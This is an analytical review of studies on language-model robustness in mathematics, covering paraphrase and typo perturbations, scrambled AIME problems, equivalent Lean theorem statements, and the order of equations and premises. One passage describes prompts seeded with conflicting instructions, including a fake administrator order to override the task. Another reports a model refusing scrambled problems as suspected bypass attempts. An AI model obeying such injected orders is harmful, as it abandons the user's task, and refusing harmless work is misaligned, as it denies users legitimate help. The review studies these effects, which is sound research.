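*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) separates kinds of change that *MathRobust-LV* combines. It uses the 100 GSM8K questions behind GSM-Symbolic but keeps their original numbers. A language model rewrote the questions in six ways that should preserve the answer, at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks, some done by another language model, removed versions that changed the meaning, which left 4,084 tests.

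Golsefid's stability score gives more weight to tests in which more of the text changed. It is the sum of c × d divided by the sum of d, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and d is the fraction of the text that changed. The table below shows it as a percentage, alongside ordinary accuracy on the unchanged questions.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
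|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Paraphrasing lowered each model's score by 2 to 4 points. Changing the layout while keeping every word and number made no difference to o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 8 points. Typing errors seriously lowered the score of only Phi-4-mini, a small open model. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the checks removed different versions for each kind of change. That may explain some odd results, such as Phi-4-mini doing better on padded questions than on the originals.

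All four models did much worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to consider another method to a supposed order from an administrator to override the task. The stored answer stayed the same, so a model that obeyed the added instruction got no credit. But telling a model to ignore the question changes the content of the prompt, so such a prompt doesn't meet the standard for equivalent rewrites. The result concerns which instructions a model should obey more than its sensitivity to wording.

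### AIME problems in scrambled text

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark, which Golikov and colleagues published in April 2026, applies 13 transformations to AIME problems. These are much more extreme than the layout changes a person might make, and they fall into four groups.

| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replacing words with their opposites; wrapping terms in meaningless labels |
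| Reversal | Reversing the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the characters in each word |
| Two problems at once | Alternating the lines, words or characters of two problems, only one of which the model should solve |
| Text in a grid | Writing the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or in rows or columns that alternate in direction |

With its words in reverse order, the problem from the start of the report becomes:

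> xy. Find 4. = y − x and 10 = y + x with numbers real be y and x Let

In every version except the "not not" one, the prompt explains the rule and tells the model to restore the original problem before solving it. A solver who skips this step can easily go wrong, since the scrambled text seems to mean y − x = 4 when the original means x − y = 4.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only small average drops, but two open models, Qwen3 30B and Nemotron 7B, lost 47 percent and 53 percent. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude 4.6 Opus refused so many of the prompts because its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to bypass them. Those refusals are a damaging response to surface form, but they don't show that the model couldn't solve the problems.

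Most of these tests measure decoding as well as mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems when the text ran in rows that alternated in direction, but only 65 percent when the same text ran in columns. Qwen3 30B fell from 16 percent to about 1 percent. The mathematics was the same in both layouts, so the difference probably comes mainly from recovering the text. Qwen3 also scored zero on some transformations that split words into single characters, which disrupts how a model divides text into tokens.

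Length limits also contributed to some failures. Nemotron 7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems arranged around a rectangle and solved none of them. The limit was 32,000 tokens, and any response that reached it counted as wrong.

The researchers do not report how often each model restored the original text correctly, so the scores don't separate decoding failures from errors in the mathematics that followed. The substitutions are the closest of the 13 to ordinary rewording, and all eight models handled them relatively well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests.

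## Do theorem provers treat equivalent formal statements alike?

Small open theorem provers do not treat equivalent formal statements alike, although the average effect is modest. In a 2026 test of three provers that do not use long reasoning, replacing each statement with a randomly chosen equivalent lowered the share of problems solved in eight attempts by 2 to 7 percentage points. On some problems, whether a prover could find a proof at all depended on the wording. Dividing the attempts among several forms of a statement recovers much of the loss.

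### Why Lean makes a clean test

In tests that use ordinary language, rewording a problem sometimes changes its meaning by accident, and the scoring sometimes misses a correct answer. Lean largely avoids both problems. It can check a proof that two statements are equivalent, and it checks every proof a prover writes, so a correct proof gets credit even if its format is unusual.

Lean's checker treats two statements as equivalent if they differ only in their variable names, because Lean's internal form replaces the names with numbers that point to where each variable was introduced. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) describes this method in its glossary. A prover based on a language model, however, still receives the names as text.

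Other rewrites need a certificate, which is a Lean proof that each statement follows from the other. In one problem that Olejniczak and colleagues use, a set S contains exactly the positive whole numbers x with x² + 4x + 4 < 20, and the task is to prove that S has 2 elements. The rewrite has (x + 2)² < 20 instead and puts the 2 on the left of the final equation. One half of the certificate works like this:

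1. Derive the rewritten condition from the original one.
2. Apply the rewritten theorem, which gives 2 = |S|.
3. Swap the sides to get |S| = 2.

The certificate matches the conditions and the conclusion separately because a looser test that only checked whether two theorems imply each other would accept too much. Any two true theorems trivially imply each other, since a proof of one can ignore the other.

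Equivalent statements can still differ in difficulty. Lean treats n + 1 and 1 + n as different expressions, and Olejniczak and colleagues show a one-step proof that works for n + 1 but fails for 1 + n. A prover may interpret both forms equally well and still need an extra step for one of them. Success invariance, the requirement that s(T) = s(T′) for equivalent statements, does not account for this difference in difficulty.

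### Rewriting 488 competition problems

The test set, miniF2F-rw, is based on miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems in Lean. Half are a validation split, which developers can use while building a prover, and the rest are a test split for the final evaluation.

GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 rewrites of each problem. Typical rewrites changed x² to x · x, a/b = c to a = c · b, or a statement about divisibility to one about remainders. The researchers removed rewrites that made a problem needlessly complicated, such as by writing 1 as 0!, or that simplified its algebra. They then looked for certificates, first with standard Lean tactics (commands that carry out proof steps) and then with the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. This left 5,726 of more than 7,500 statements.

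DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is also one of the provers tested. Rewrites that it could not prove equivalent to the original were more likely to be excluded, so the measured drop in its performance may be slightly too small.

The three provers have about 7 billion parameters each and write a proof without reasoning first. Each prover made 64 attempts at every statement. The researchers used these to estimate how often at least one of eight attempts would succeed, either on the original statement or on one randomly chosen rewrite.

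| Prover | Split | Original | Random rewrite | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Validation | 57.7 | 51.6 | −6.1 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Test | 51.7 | 47.4 | −4.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Validation | 58.6 | 53.9 | −4.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Test | 52.9 | 49.5 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Validation | 78.4 | 71.1 | −7.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Test | 61.7 | 59.7 | −2.0 |

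The total for random rewrites has a standard deviation of about 1 point, depending on which rewrites are chosen. If the originals were just another set of equivalent forms, their total would usually fall within 2 points of the average for the rewrites. Five of the six drops are clearly larger than 2 points, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's drop on the test split is borderline.

Differences on single problems can be much larger than these averages. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at some originals but succeeded in 8 or even all 16 of its attempts at a rewrite. Chance can't explain this, because a prover with a 5 percent success rate would fail 64 times in a row only about 4 percent of the time and would practically never succeed 16 times in a row. These examples show that the original is not always the easier form, but not how common such cases are, because the researchers picked them for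 being striking.

### Why the validation problems show a larger drop

All three provers lost more on the validation split, and the difference was greatest for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the surface form of the validation problems. Developers choose between versions of a model by their validation scores, which favors versions that happen to do well on those exact statements. Some also train on the problems; *EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists the validation split among its training data sources.

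The scores fit this explanation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 16.7 points higher on the validation originals than on the test originals, but only 11.4 points higher on the validation rewrites than on the test rewrites. But the two splits contain different problems, and the validation problems may have more expressions that become awkward when rewritten. For a prover facing new problems, the test split gives the better estimate of the effect of rewriting, which is 2 to 4 points.

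Some statements in miniF2F can't be proved in any form. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrected sixteen of them. Any that remain in miniF2F-rw count as failures both before and after rewriting, so they slightly reduce the measured average drop.

### Provers that reason first

In a smaller test, Olejniczak and colleagues ran three provers that reason at length before writing a proof. The table shows the results on the test split.

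| Prover | Original, 1 attempt | Rewrite, 1 attempt | Original, 32 attempts | Rewrite, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9 | 56.0 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, reasoning | 58.0 | 53.4 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 55.0 | 52.2 | 71.3 | 70.7 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes provers less sensitive to rewrites. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 allows the most direct comparison because it can run with or without reasoning. With eight attempts, reasoning reduced the drop caused by rewriting from 7.3 points to 2.2 on the validation split. On the test split, the drop was 2.0 points without reasoning and 2.5 with it. Reasoning may therefore have helped mainly with problems whose original wording the model already favored.

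### Renaming everything in a small theory

GPT-5.4 also renamed variables and hypotheses in a fifth of each problem's rewrites, but the researchers do not report those results separately. Li (2026) tested renaming alone in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, using the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems at five levels, up to completely random strings. Five models each tried every exercise five times at each level.

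Accuracy differed significantly between levels for GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), and Li reports that both did worse with scrambled names. The differences were not significant for DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16), GPT-5 (p = 0.09) or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31). But a test with only 68 exercises can easily miss a small drop, and GPT-5's result is close to significance, so Li's conclusion that reasoning models maintain the same accuracy is too strong.

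Replacing theorem names with random strings is also a harsher change than renaming x to y, because a name like `add_comm` indicates that the theorem concerns the commutativity of addition. The full statements were still in the prompt, but a model had to read them to find the one it needed. All five models took significantly longer with scrambled names. Some of the extra time may have gone into writing the names, since random strings usually take more tokens than ordinary words.

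### Spreading the attempts over several forms

If a prover's success depends on the wording, one remedy is to try several wordings. Olejniczak and colleagues call this a rewriting ensemble. With N attempts and K equivalent forms, it makes N/K attempts at each form. Lean checks the results, and any valid proof becomes a proof of the original through the known steps between the two statements. If the success rates on the forms are s₁, …, s_K and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one proof is

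1 − (1 − s₁)^(N/K) × … × (1 − s_K)^(N/K).

Suppose a prover has eight attempts at a problem that can be stated in two forms. It never solves the first form, and it solves the second with probability 0.2 on each attempt. If it makes all eight attempts at the second form, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83 percent. If it picks one form at random for all eight attempts, its chance of success is half that, about 42 percent. If it makes four attempts at each form, its chance is 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent.

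The even split succeeds more often because later attempts at the same form add less than the first few. Let a be the probability that four attempts at the first form all fail, and b the same probability for the second form. Spending all eight attempts on one form chosen at random fails with probability (a² + b²)/2, and splitting them evenly fails with probability ab. The difference is (a − b)²/2, which is positive unless the two forms are equally easy.

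An ensemble can still do worse than using only the original statement. In the example, if a prover started with the easier form, splitting its attempts would lower its success rate from 83 to 59 percent. The researchers prove that using more forms never lowers the expected success rate, assuming that no form looks more promising than another in advance. That assumption is doubtful for provers that tend to do better on the original wording.

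The table shows the results with 64 attempts. One ensemble used eight certified rewrites from miniF2F-rw. The other used the original statement and seven rewrites that a program generated during the test.

| Prover | Split | Original | One random rewrite | Eight certified rewrites | Original plus seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Validation | 64.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Test | 57.8 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
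| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Validation | 64.3 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Test | 59.0 | 56.4 | 59.9 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Validation | 79.5 | 75.3 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Test | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 67.6 |

Both ensembles always beat a single random rewrite. Their advantage over the original statement was small and inconsistent, and Goedel-Prover-SFT did best with the original alone.

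The program generates new forms by applying equalities and equivalences from Lean's standard mathematical library, and GPT-5.4 rewrites each result as a readable statement. The program then keeps the seven forms with the lowest average surprisal per token, on the theory that a prover does better with familiar text. The researchers did not compare these with seven random forms, so it is unclear how much the selection helps. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 81.5 percent on the validation set with the full method, 80.6 percent without GPT-5.4's rewriting, and 79.5 percent with the original statements alone.

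Another way to use the same computation is to let the prover reason. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses roughly as many tokens in eight attempts with reasoning as in 64 without it. In those eight attempts, it solved 71.0 percent of the test problems, more than either ensemble, but only 78.1 percent of the validation problems.

### Inequalities with a twist

The ensemble's largest gain came on Ineq-Comp, a benchmark that Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, built from 75 simple inequalities. Each one has two variants. Suppose the starting point is x² + y² ≥ 2xy for non-negative x and y. The variants could be:

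- **Type I**, which multiplies two copies with different variables: (x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw
- **Type II**, which changes the variables, here by taking square roots: x + y ≥ 2√x√y

These variants are closely related to the original but not certified as equivalent to it. A proof of the Type I variant must prove two inequalities and combine them, so some drop in the solve rate is reasonable. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in 32 attempts, averaged over the benchmark's three groups of problems.

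| Prover | Original | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 43.5 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| STP | 50.0 | 13.8 | 22.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 50.2 | 18.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, reasoning | 66.2 | 47.0 | 42.1 |

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the provers rarely used the classical inequalities that the problems call for, which likely explains these large drops. Instead, the provers relied on `nlinarith`, a Lean tactic that tries to prove an inequality automatically, often from the fact that squares are non-negative. This can work on a short inequality without any insight into its structure, but doubling the number of variables probably makes the search much harder. OpenAI's o3, working in ordinary language, reliably broke similar problems into their parts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 may have held up better because it learned in training to divide problems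 this way.

The researchers also put a complete Lean proof of the original inequality in the prompt, which helped a lot. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average success rose from 18.9 to 35.7 percent on Type I problems and from 20.5 to 37.3 percent on Type II. The main exception was Type I problems based on the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, where success fell from 10.9 to 8.0 percent. Despite these gains, the researchers report that models continued to struggle, and they conclude that the weakness lies in combining known results.

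The rewriting ensemble raised the score of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning on the variants from 37.3 to 45.5 percent at 64 attempts, or about 12 more problems out of 150. The gain was much smaller for Goedel-Prover-DPO, from 15.3 to 17.0 percent. On the original inequalities, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score fell from 66.7 to 64.7 percent. A rewrite may sometimes undo part of the change that made a variant difficult.

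### Training on equivalent statements

Tian and colleagues tried to reduce sensitivity through training. Their program rewrites Lean statements using seven rules, such as reordering the hypotheses, swapping the sides of an equation or replacing a < b with b > a. They combined these rewrites with problems that language models had created by changing the difficulty or subject of existing ones. The resulting prover, EvolProver, has 7 billion parameters and does not reason before writing a proof. The table shows its results with 32 attempts after training on different data.

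| Training data | miniF2F test | Ineq-Comp originals | Ineq-Comp variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 52.1 | 43.3 | 14.9 |
| Public data and new problems | 68.2 | 50.4 | 33.1 |
| Public data, new problems and equivalent rewrites | 69.8 | 52.2 | 34.0 |

EvolProver's score on the variants rose by 19 points, more than doubling, but the equivalent rewrites added only about 1 of those points, and the rest came with the new problems. Two stronger provers wrote the proofs for the added training data, so EvolProver may have improved partly by imitating their proofs.

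Tian and colleagues did not train a version on equivalent rewrites alone. They considered this infeasible because their program rewrites the newly created problems, but the seven rules would work just as well on the public statements. Training a prover on only those rewrites, then testing it on certified rewrites, would show more directly whether such training brings it closer to success invariance.

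### Results on stronger provers

The provers in these tests are far from the best. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a score of 99.6 percent on miniF2F for ByteDance's Seed-Prover in July 2025. A score that high leaves almost no room to detect a preference for the original wording on problems of this difficulty, so testing the strongest systems would require certified rewrites of harder theorems.

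Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, tested newer open provers on altered miniF2F problems, and every one lost accuracy. Their own 32-billion-parameter model, which solves 93.0 percent of the original test problems, did best. But their alterations include generalising a theorem and proposing a related lemma, which can change a problem's content and difficulty, so the losses don't measure how much these provers depend on surface form.

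## Do models order equations and proofs the way mathematicians do?

For nine out of ten well-known equations and proofs, four small language models from 2024 gave the textbook order a higher probability than nearly all other orders. Mathematicians mostly use that order too, but the models may have given it a high probability because it is common in training text, without having learned the reasons for it. Order can also affect whether a model solves a problem. Four older models scored 7 to 16 percentage points lower on school problems when the sentences were rearranged, although the researchers had searched for arrangements that caused errors.

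### Candies and trading cards

The equations 4 + 3x = 9x − 2 and 9x − 2 = 4 + 3x are the same except that the sides are swapped, and both give x = 1. Boguraev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to act as a school teacher and write a word problem for each. The table shows the two problems, slightly shortened.

| Equation | Word problem |
|---|---|
| 4 + 3x = 9x − 2 | Sally starts with 4 candies and gets 3 for each of her stickers. Jimmy gets 9 for each of his stickers but loses 2. They end up with equal numbers of candies. How many stickers does each have? |
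| 9x − 2 = 4 + 3x | Alex owns nine equal packs of trading cards. After giving away 2 cards, he has 4 more than three packs contain. How many cards are in a pack? |

In a separate prompt, the researchers then gave GPT-4o only the word problem and asked for the equation behind it. They repeated this for 1,000 pairs of randomly generated equations. GPT-4o returned the original equation 52 percent of the time and its mirror image only three times, which they report as 0.2 percent. If the word problems had contained no information about the original order, GPT-4o would have returned the two about equally often.

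The paper does not report what GPT-4o wrote in the other 48 percent of cases. The model may have made a different change, such as writing 3x + 4 for "4 more than three packs". Random equations can also make poor word problems. One of the researchers' examples, 2x + 3 = 4 − 5x, has the solution 1/7, which is hard to fit into a problem about counting stickers.

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that models interpret the equals sign in a humanlike way. But the result may only show that GPT-4o mentions the left side first. In the candy problem, the sentence about Sally matches the left side and the sentence about Jimmy matches the right. A simple program could turn each side into a sentence, translate the sentences back in the same order, and recover the original equation every time without any knowledge of how people use equations. Swapping the two sentences before asking for the equation would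 test this explanation, but the researchers do not report doing so.

The trading-card problem fits their conclusion slightly better. There the left side becomes a story about what Alex does, and the right side describes how many cards he has afterwards, so the two sides play different roles. But this is only one example, and the researchers did not measure how often the roles differed. The same model also wrote and read the problems, so another reader might recover the order less reliably. GPT-4o did not have to solve any of the equations, so the experiment does not show whether their order affects its accuracy.

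### Equations that mathematicians found backwards

For their other experiment, Boguraev and colleagues took ten equations and proofs from a 2022 article by Alison Mirin and Paul Dawkins, who had shown mathematicians equations in an unnatural order. *Sameness of Representation of Mathematical Entities* (Mirin, 2021) describes the interviews in detail. All nine participants had graduate degrees in mathematics and had taught it at a university. Mirin told them the study was about how experts read and write mathematics, without mentioning the equals sign, and noted whether they objected to the order. Sociologists call this a breaching experiment, because the researcher breaks a supposed rule to see whether anyone reacts.

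One passage comes from a proof that k³ − k is divisible by 6 for every natural number k. The proof assumes this for n and has to show it for n + 1. The usual order is

(n + 1)³ − (n + 1) = (n³ + 3n² + 3n + 1) − (n + 1) = (n³ − n) + (3n² + 3n) = (n³ − n) + 3n(n + 1).

In the last expression, n³ − n is divisible by 6 by assumption, and 3n(n + 1) is divisible by 6 because either n or n + 1 is even. Mirin's version ran in the opposite direction. Every equality still held, but 3n(n + 1) appeared before there was any apparent reason for it, and one mathematician complained, "Who is this? I don't know her."

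Other objections were about how a reader would use the equation. Three of the seven people who saw the distributive law written as xy + xz = x(y + z) said the name no longer fitted, because in that order it looked like a rule for factoring. Participants also tended to want the topic of an equation on the left and the explanation on the right.

The participants did not object to every reversal. Only two of nine objected to the reversed definition of a homomorphism, a function that respects the operations of two algebraic structures. None of the four who saw a reversed set-theory proof objected, but three did not know the field or its notation well. Some later said they had noticed an odd order but had not thought it worth mentioning. Their own writing was more uniform. When Mirin asked for the rule for the derivative of a sum, all nine wrote (f + g)′ = f′ + g′.

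### Which order has the lowest surprisal?

Boguraev and colleagues tested whether models assign higher probability to equations written in the usual order. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two models specialised in mathematics, Mathstral 7B and Qwen2-Math 7B. For each order, they calculated the average surprisal per token, given the text that introduces the equation.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2. If the same tokens in another order have the probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the average is 3. The first text has a total probability of 1/64 and the second 1/512, so the first is eight times as likely under the model. Over 20 tokens, an average difference of one unit per token makes one text about a million times as likely as the other.

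A one-line rule has two possible orders, a chain of five expressions has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and a chain of six has 720. The table compares the models' preferences with the objections in Mirin's interviews. A model counts as preferring the usual order if its surprisal is lower for that order.

| Item | Usual order | Mathematicians who objected to another order | Models that preferred the usual order |
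|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive law | x(y + z) = xy + xz | 3 of 7 | All four |
| Three exponent rules | For example, (bˣ)ʸ = bˣʸ | 2 of 3 | All four, for each rule |
| Homomorphism | φ(x ⋆ y) = φ(x) ⋆′ φ(y) | 2 of 9 | All four |
| Product rule | (fg)′ = fg′ + f′g | 6 of 9 | No clear preference |
| Divisibility by 6 | From (n + 1)³ − (n + 1) to (n³ − n) + 3n(n + 1) | 7 of 8 | All four |
| Set-theory proof | From ⋃a⁺ to a | 0 of 4 | All four |
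| Difference quotient | From (f(x + h) − f(x))/((x + h) − x) to 2x + h | 8 of 9 | Only a few orders did better |
| Identity-element proof | From s′ to φ(e) ⋆′ s′ | 8 of 8 | Only a few orders did better |

For the difference quotient, the usual order was in the 99.6th percentile, so about three of the 720 possible orders ranked higher. For the identity-element proof, it was in the 98.3rd percentile, so about two of the 120 possible orders ranked higher. The specialised models did not differ significantly from the general ones.

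The models' preferences match the textbooks more closely than they match the mathematicians' objections. All four models preferred the usual order of the set-theory proof, even though no mathematician objected to changing it. They had no clear preference for the usual product rule, although six of nine mathematicians objected to the reversed version. Surprisal measures what text a model expects, so it is fairer to compare the models with what mathematicians write. The mathematicians' writing was also much more consistent than their objections.

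The exception for the product rule may be a labelling mistake. The appendix of Boguraev and colleagues' paper lists fg′ + f′g = (fg)′ as the natural order, but this is the reversed version in Mirin's interviews. In the reworded item, which uses f(x) and g(x), the order labelled natural has the derivative of the product on the left, and the models preferred it. Boguraev and colleagues attribute the exception to the unusual notation of the original item. If the appendix matches what they ran, however, the models may have favored the textbook order in all ten cases.

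### Convention, frequency or predictability?

To check whether the models had memorised the equations, the researchers reworded the items, replaced the variables with emojis, and did both together. Most of the preferences remained. The preference for the rule bˣ · bʸ = bˣ⁺ʸ disappeared after rewording, even though only the introduction to the formula had changed, from "Recall the Properties of Exponents" to "Here are some exponent properties". That preference was therefore probably weak to begin with.

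The emoji test makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing exact strings, but it does not rule out an effect of how often each order appears in the training data. With emojis, the distributive law still has a bracketed sum on the left and two products on the right. A model trained on many examples of this pattern will assign a high probability to it whatever the symbols are. The effects of frequency and convention are also hard to separate, because mathematicians' conventions make some orders more frequent.

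A better test would put the same equation in two contexts that call for opposite orders. In a lesson on factoring, xy + xz = x(y + z) is more useful, as Mirin's participants pointed out. If a model's preference also switched in that context, the formula's frequency alone could not explain the switch.

In the usual order of the longer chains, each expression differs only slightly from the one before, which makes it easy to predict. In most of the other 119 or 719 orders, adjacent expressions have less in common. A model could therefore favor the usual order over most alternatives without being sensitive to the chain's direction. Similarity between adjacent expressions can't be the whole explanation, because in the divisibility and set-theory proofs the usual order also beat its exact reverse, which has equally small steps.

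The introduction may explain the direction in the divisibility proof. It mentions (n + 1)³ − (n + 1) immediately before the chain, so a chain that starts with the same expression is easier to predict. Mathematicians explained some of their own preferences similarly, saying that a new sentence should begin with what the last one ended on. An order that helps readers may therefore have lower surprisal simply because it keeps related text together.

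Mathematicians do not always agree on a natural order either. For the identity-element proof, some of Mirin's participants wanted to start with s′, because the previous sentence had just introduced it. Others wanted to start with φ(e) ⋆′ s′ and show that it equals s′, because the theorem is about φ(e). Boguraev and colleagues counted only the first order as natural.

### When rearranged facts cost accuracy

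In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of premises affects how well models solve problems. They first used logic puzzles whose rules contained nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz". Each puzzle listed some facts about Alice and asked the model to prove another. An answer counted as correct only if every step was valid.

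The researchers compared the order of the rules with the order in which a proof needs them, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

If a proof uses rules 1, 2 and 3 in that order and the puzzle lists them as 2, 1, 3, then two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. τ is 1 when the rules are listed in proof order and −1 when they are listed in reverse. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs for puzzles with 12 rules, all needed for the proof.

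| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. They tended to apply rules in the order listed, and if the next rule did not apply yet, they often invented the fact it needed. GPT-4-turbo invented facts in 1.5 percent of its answers when the rules were in proof order and in 12.5 percent when the order was reversed. This is brittleness, because no reasonable interpretation of the puzzle makes an invented fact true.

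Chen and colleagues also rearranged the text of 220 GSM8K problems, leaving the question at the end and checking by hand that the answer stayed the same. The last two columns of the table below show how many problems a model solved only before or only after the change, estimated from the published percentages.

| Model | Original (%) | Rearranged (%) | Solved only before | Solved only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
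| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 | 52 | 18 |

Losses clearly outnumber gains for every model, whereas the two were nearly balanced when PutnamGAP used descriptive variable names. But the drops are inflated because a program tried different orders until a model failed, and the researchers used that order in their rewrite if it left the problem's answer unchanged. An ordinary rearrangement would probably lower scores less.

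In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. In the rearranged version, the detail that he lost 10 bills on the way home appears only after these steps. The correct calculation starts with 50 − 10 = 40 bills. Spending half leaves 20 bills, or $400, which becomes $1,200 and then 240 five-dollar bills. All four models solved the original and failed the rearranged version. The published wrong answer is 290, which results from subtracting the 10 bills at the end.

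This mistake is understandable because readers usually assume that a story tells events in order, but the text makes clear when Thomas lost the bills. Chen and colleagues attributed 45 percent of the GPT-4-turbo errors they analysed to overlooking the order of events, and 22 to 35 percent of those from the other models. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that premise-order effects show that models are sensitive to how people communicate, rather than brittle. That is plausible for the problem about the bills but much less so for the invented facts in the logic puzzles.

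Models also differ in which unusual orders they handle best. GPT-4-turbo did better with fully reversed rules than with partly shuffled ones, while PaLM 2-L did worst with full reversal. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score on one type of argument from 0 to about 80 percent but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports that shuffling witness statements helped GPT-4o and hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single convention shared by all models would not easily explain these opposite effects, although the tests involve logic rather than mathematics.

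### The order of steps in training

There is also a practical reason to put the steps of a proof in a particular order. Because a language model predicts each token from earlier text, a step can help with the answer only if it comes first. An, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, tested this by training models on a million multiplications of four-digit numbers, with the working written out in one of three orders:

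- **Steps, then answer:** the models learned the task far more efficiently than with either of the other orders.
- **Reversed steps, then answer:** the models got a few test problems right late in training.
- **Answer, then reversed steps:** the models never got a test problem right.

A model that started from random weights, with no earlier training on human text, showed the same pattern, so the pattern can't be due only to conventions learned from such text. Like models, mathematicians write from left to right and often need one result to reach the next, and these shared constraints may explain some of the agreement between them.

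An and colleagues found a similar effect with short logic proofs in Lean. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B on 20,000 proofs, either in their normal order or reversed. Training on the normal order raised the success rate on new theorems by 11 percentage points, or by 20 points on a measure that checked only the proof commands.

An and colleagues argue that textbook order is often a poor order to learn from. To show that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive, a textbook might rewrite it as x² + 4x + 4 + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, and only then mention that a square is never negative. A student who does not know the plan cannot tell why the first step is useful. An and colleagues would put the fact about squares first. They list nine proofs, from two chapters of a graduate textbook on real analysis, that introduce the key idea too late.

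Their experiments do not test this argument about textbooks. Reversing a whole proof is a much more drastic change than mentioning a lemma a few lines late, and they did not train a model on textbook proofs with the key idea moved forward. Still, the argument is a reason not to assume that the usual order is the best one, since an order that makes a proof easy to check may not make it easy to discover.

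### Rearranged text and newer models

No one appears to have repeated either Boguraev experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The reversed AIME problems from Golikov and colleagues do not show how newer models handle an unannounced change of order, because the prompt explained the reversal.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled finished chains of thought for AIME 2025 problems and asked models to give the final answer. OLMo-3.1-32B was correct 78 percent of the time with either the lines or the individual words shuffled, but only about 1 percent of the time with the tokens shuffled, which breaks words apart. A version of the model without instruction training did equally well with shuffled lines and words, so this tolerance seems to come from the initial training on text. But extracting an answer from completed work is easier than solving the problem, and a model may need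 order much more when it has to produce the steps itself.

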